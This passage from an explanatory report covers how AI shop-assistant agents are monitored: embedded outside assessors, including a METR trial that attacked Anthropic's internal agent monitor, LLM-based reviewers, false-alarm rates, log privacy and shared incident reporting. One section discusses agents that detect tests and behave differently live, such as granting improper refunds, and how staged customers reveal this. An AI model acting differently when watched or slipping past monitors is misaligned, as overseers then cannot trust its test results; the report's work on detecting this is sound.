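The provider can inspect the memory, repeat tests and compare many shops, but it has a commercial interest in good results. The shop knows its own refund policy and hears the complaints, but may not have the expertise to run the tests. A sensible division would have the provider run the nightly tests and keep the version records, while the shop reviews conversations and refund counts. Their contract should also state how quickly each must tell the other about an incident. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, conclude that no single actor can ensure an agent's reliability.

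A customer or insurer may want more than the two companies' word. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: the company describes its agent, the company tests it, or a qualified outsider runs the same tests and signs the result. A claim gets the level of its weakest part. If an outsider has tested the refund limits but the company has only described how staff supervise the agent, the whole claim is at the lowest level.

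*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside assessors work inside the largest AI developers, with access similar to an employee's. Most outside evaluations have tested a model through an external interface before release, which does not show how well the developer monitors the agents it uses itself. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

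METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research ran the next trial at OpenAI over six days. The heads of both AI companies have since promised to host such assessors, and Anthropic's head has committed to a continuing arrangement.

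Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. They acknowledge that assessors may see trade secrets and take up employees' time, and suggest vetting and supervising assessors and making them wait before joining a competitor. Their case is persuasive for companies whose agents could cause a disaster, but it rests on two short, narrow trials. A small provider of AI shop assistants would struggle to host a permanent assessor. An annual visit, with further visits after major changes, would be more realistic, provided the assessor chooses which conversations to read.

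### Privacy, false alarms and cost

Logs detailed enough to explain an agent's mistake contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, such as a customer's reason for needing a quieter blender. Rao and colleagues describe a conflict between privacy and detail. Removing names helps, but times and activities can still identify a person. The shop could hide personal details from reviewers by default, record who reads the full text, and delete that text after a fixed period.

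If a customer asks the shop to erase a conversation, a note that the agent drew from it may remain in the agent's memory and still affect other people. The shop can use the version record to find and delete that note too. The shop then loses some evidence about why the agent behaved as it did, but that is a reasonable loss to accept in order to respect the request.

The more measures a company tracks, the more false alarms it gets. If the shop tests 20 independent measures every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, then in about 64% of weeks it will get at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously. The shop should let only a few important measures trigger automatic action and treat the rest as information.

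Many companies will want to replace reviewers with a language model that reads every conversation. Suppose the model flags 95% of unsafe conversations and 5% of safe ones.

- At a true rate of 1%, it flags about 59 conversations a day, of which fewer than 10 are unsafe.
- After the true rate doubles to 2%, it flags about 68.

The danger has doubled, but the number of flags has risen by only 15%. The flags are still useful if people check them, because they would find nine or ten unsafe actions in 59 flagged conversations, compared with about one in 100 random conversations. The shop still needs the random sample to find unsafe actions that the model doesn't flag.

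At an assumed $30 an hour, the shop's daily reviews cost about $91,000 a year, or 25 cents per conversation. A small shop with 50 conversations a day would need 16 days to reach 790, even if it read every one. It would do better to limit what the agent may do. An agent that can recommend a refund but not pay one needs much less monitoring, though a person must then approve each payment. Rao and colleagues also heard that companies have little incentive to pay for monitoring if customers do not demand it. That is a fair argument for requiring some monitoring where mistakes could injure people.

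### Agents that behave differently when tested

Nightly tests are reliable only if the agent behaves in them as it does in real conversations. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, and list deceptive behaviour as a barrier to monitoring. Bengio and colleagues describe abilities and behaviours that undermine human control as a major challenge for safety testing in practice.

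The shop can check whether the agent behaves differently in live use than in tests by sending staged customers, who contact the live agent with real orders and make the same tempting requests as in the tests. If the agent gives improper refunds in 2 of 100 tests but to 10 of 100 staged customers, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The shop should delete any notes the agent keeps from these visits.

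A gap between the test and live figures does not prove deception, because the test copy may lack something that affects the live agent, such as the chance of a five-star rating. Either way, the tests are too optimistic, and the shop should rely on the live figure until it knows the reason. Finding no gap is less conclusive, because a very capable agent might recognise the staged customers too. This is a bigger concern for the most advanced models than for a shop assistant, but it is still a reason to keep payment limits that do not depend on the agent's good behaviour.

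### Harm that no single company can see

Some harm never appears in the shop's logs. A customer who follows bad repair advice and burns his hand may go to a hospital and never write to the shop again. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the American incident practices for leaving victims exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, but they are voluntary, and a company can contact only the victims it knows about.

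Other harm is spread too thinly for one company to notice. If a fraudster uses the same trick once in each of 50 shops, each shop sees one odd refund, well within its normal rate. Someone who could see all 50 refunds would quickly notice the pattern. The provider is well placed to spot it among its own customers, but not among shops that use a competitor's agent. Similarly, one seller's sales records may look normal while pricing programs across the market keep prices high.

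Finding such patterns requires companies to report incidents to one shared body in the same format. Rao and colleagues found that existing incident databases use different criteria, that companies have few incentives to report, and that their privacy promises to customers can prevent them from sharing logs. Companies could avoid most of the privacy problem by reporting only the type of agent, the model version, the kind of unsafe action and the date. But a harm spread over thousands of people may produce no incident that any of them would think to report. To find such harms, public authorities would have to survey customers or study prices and injuries directly.
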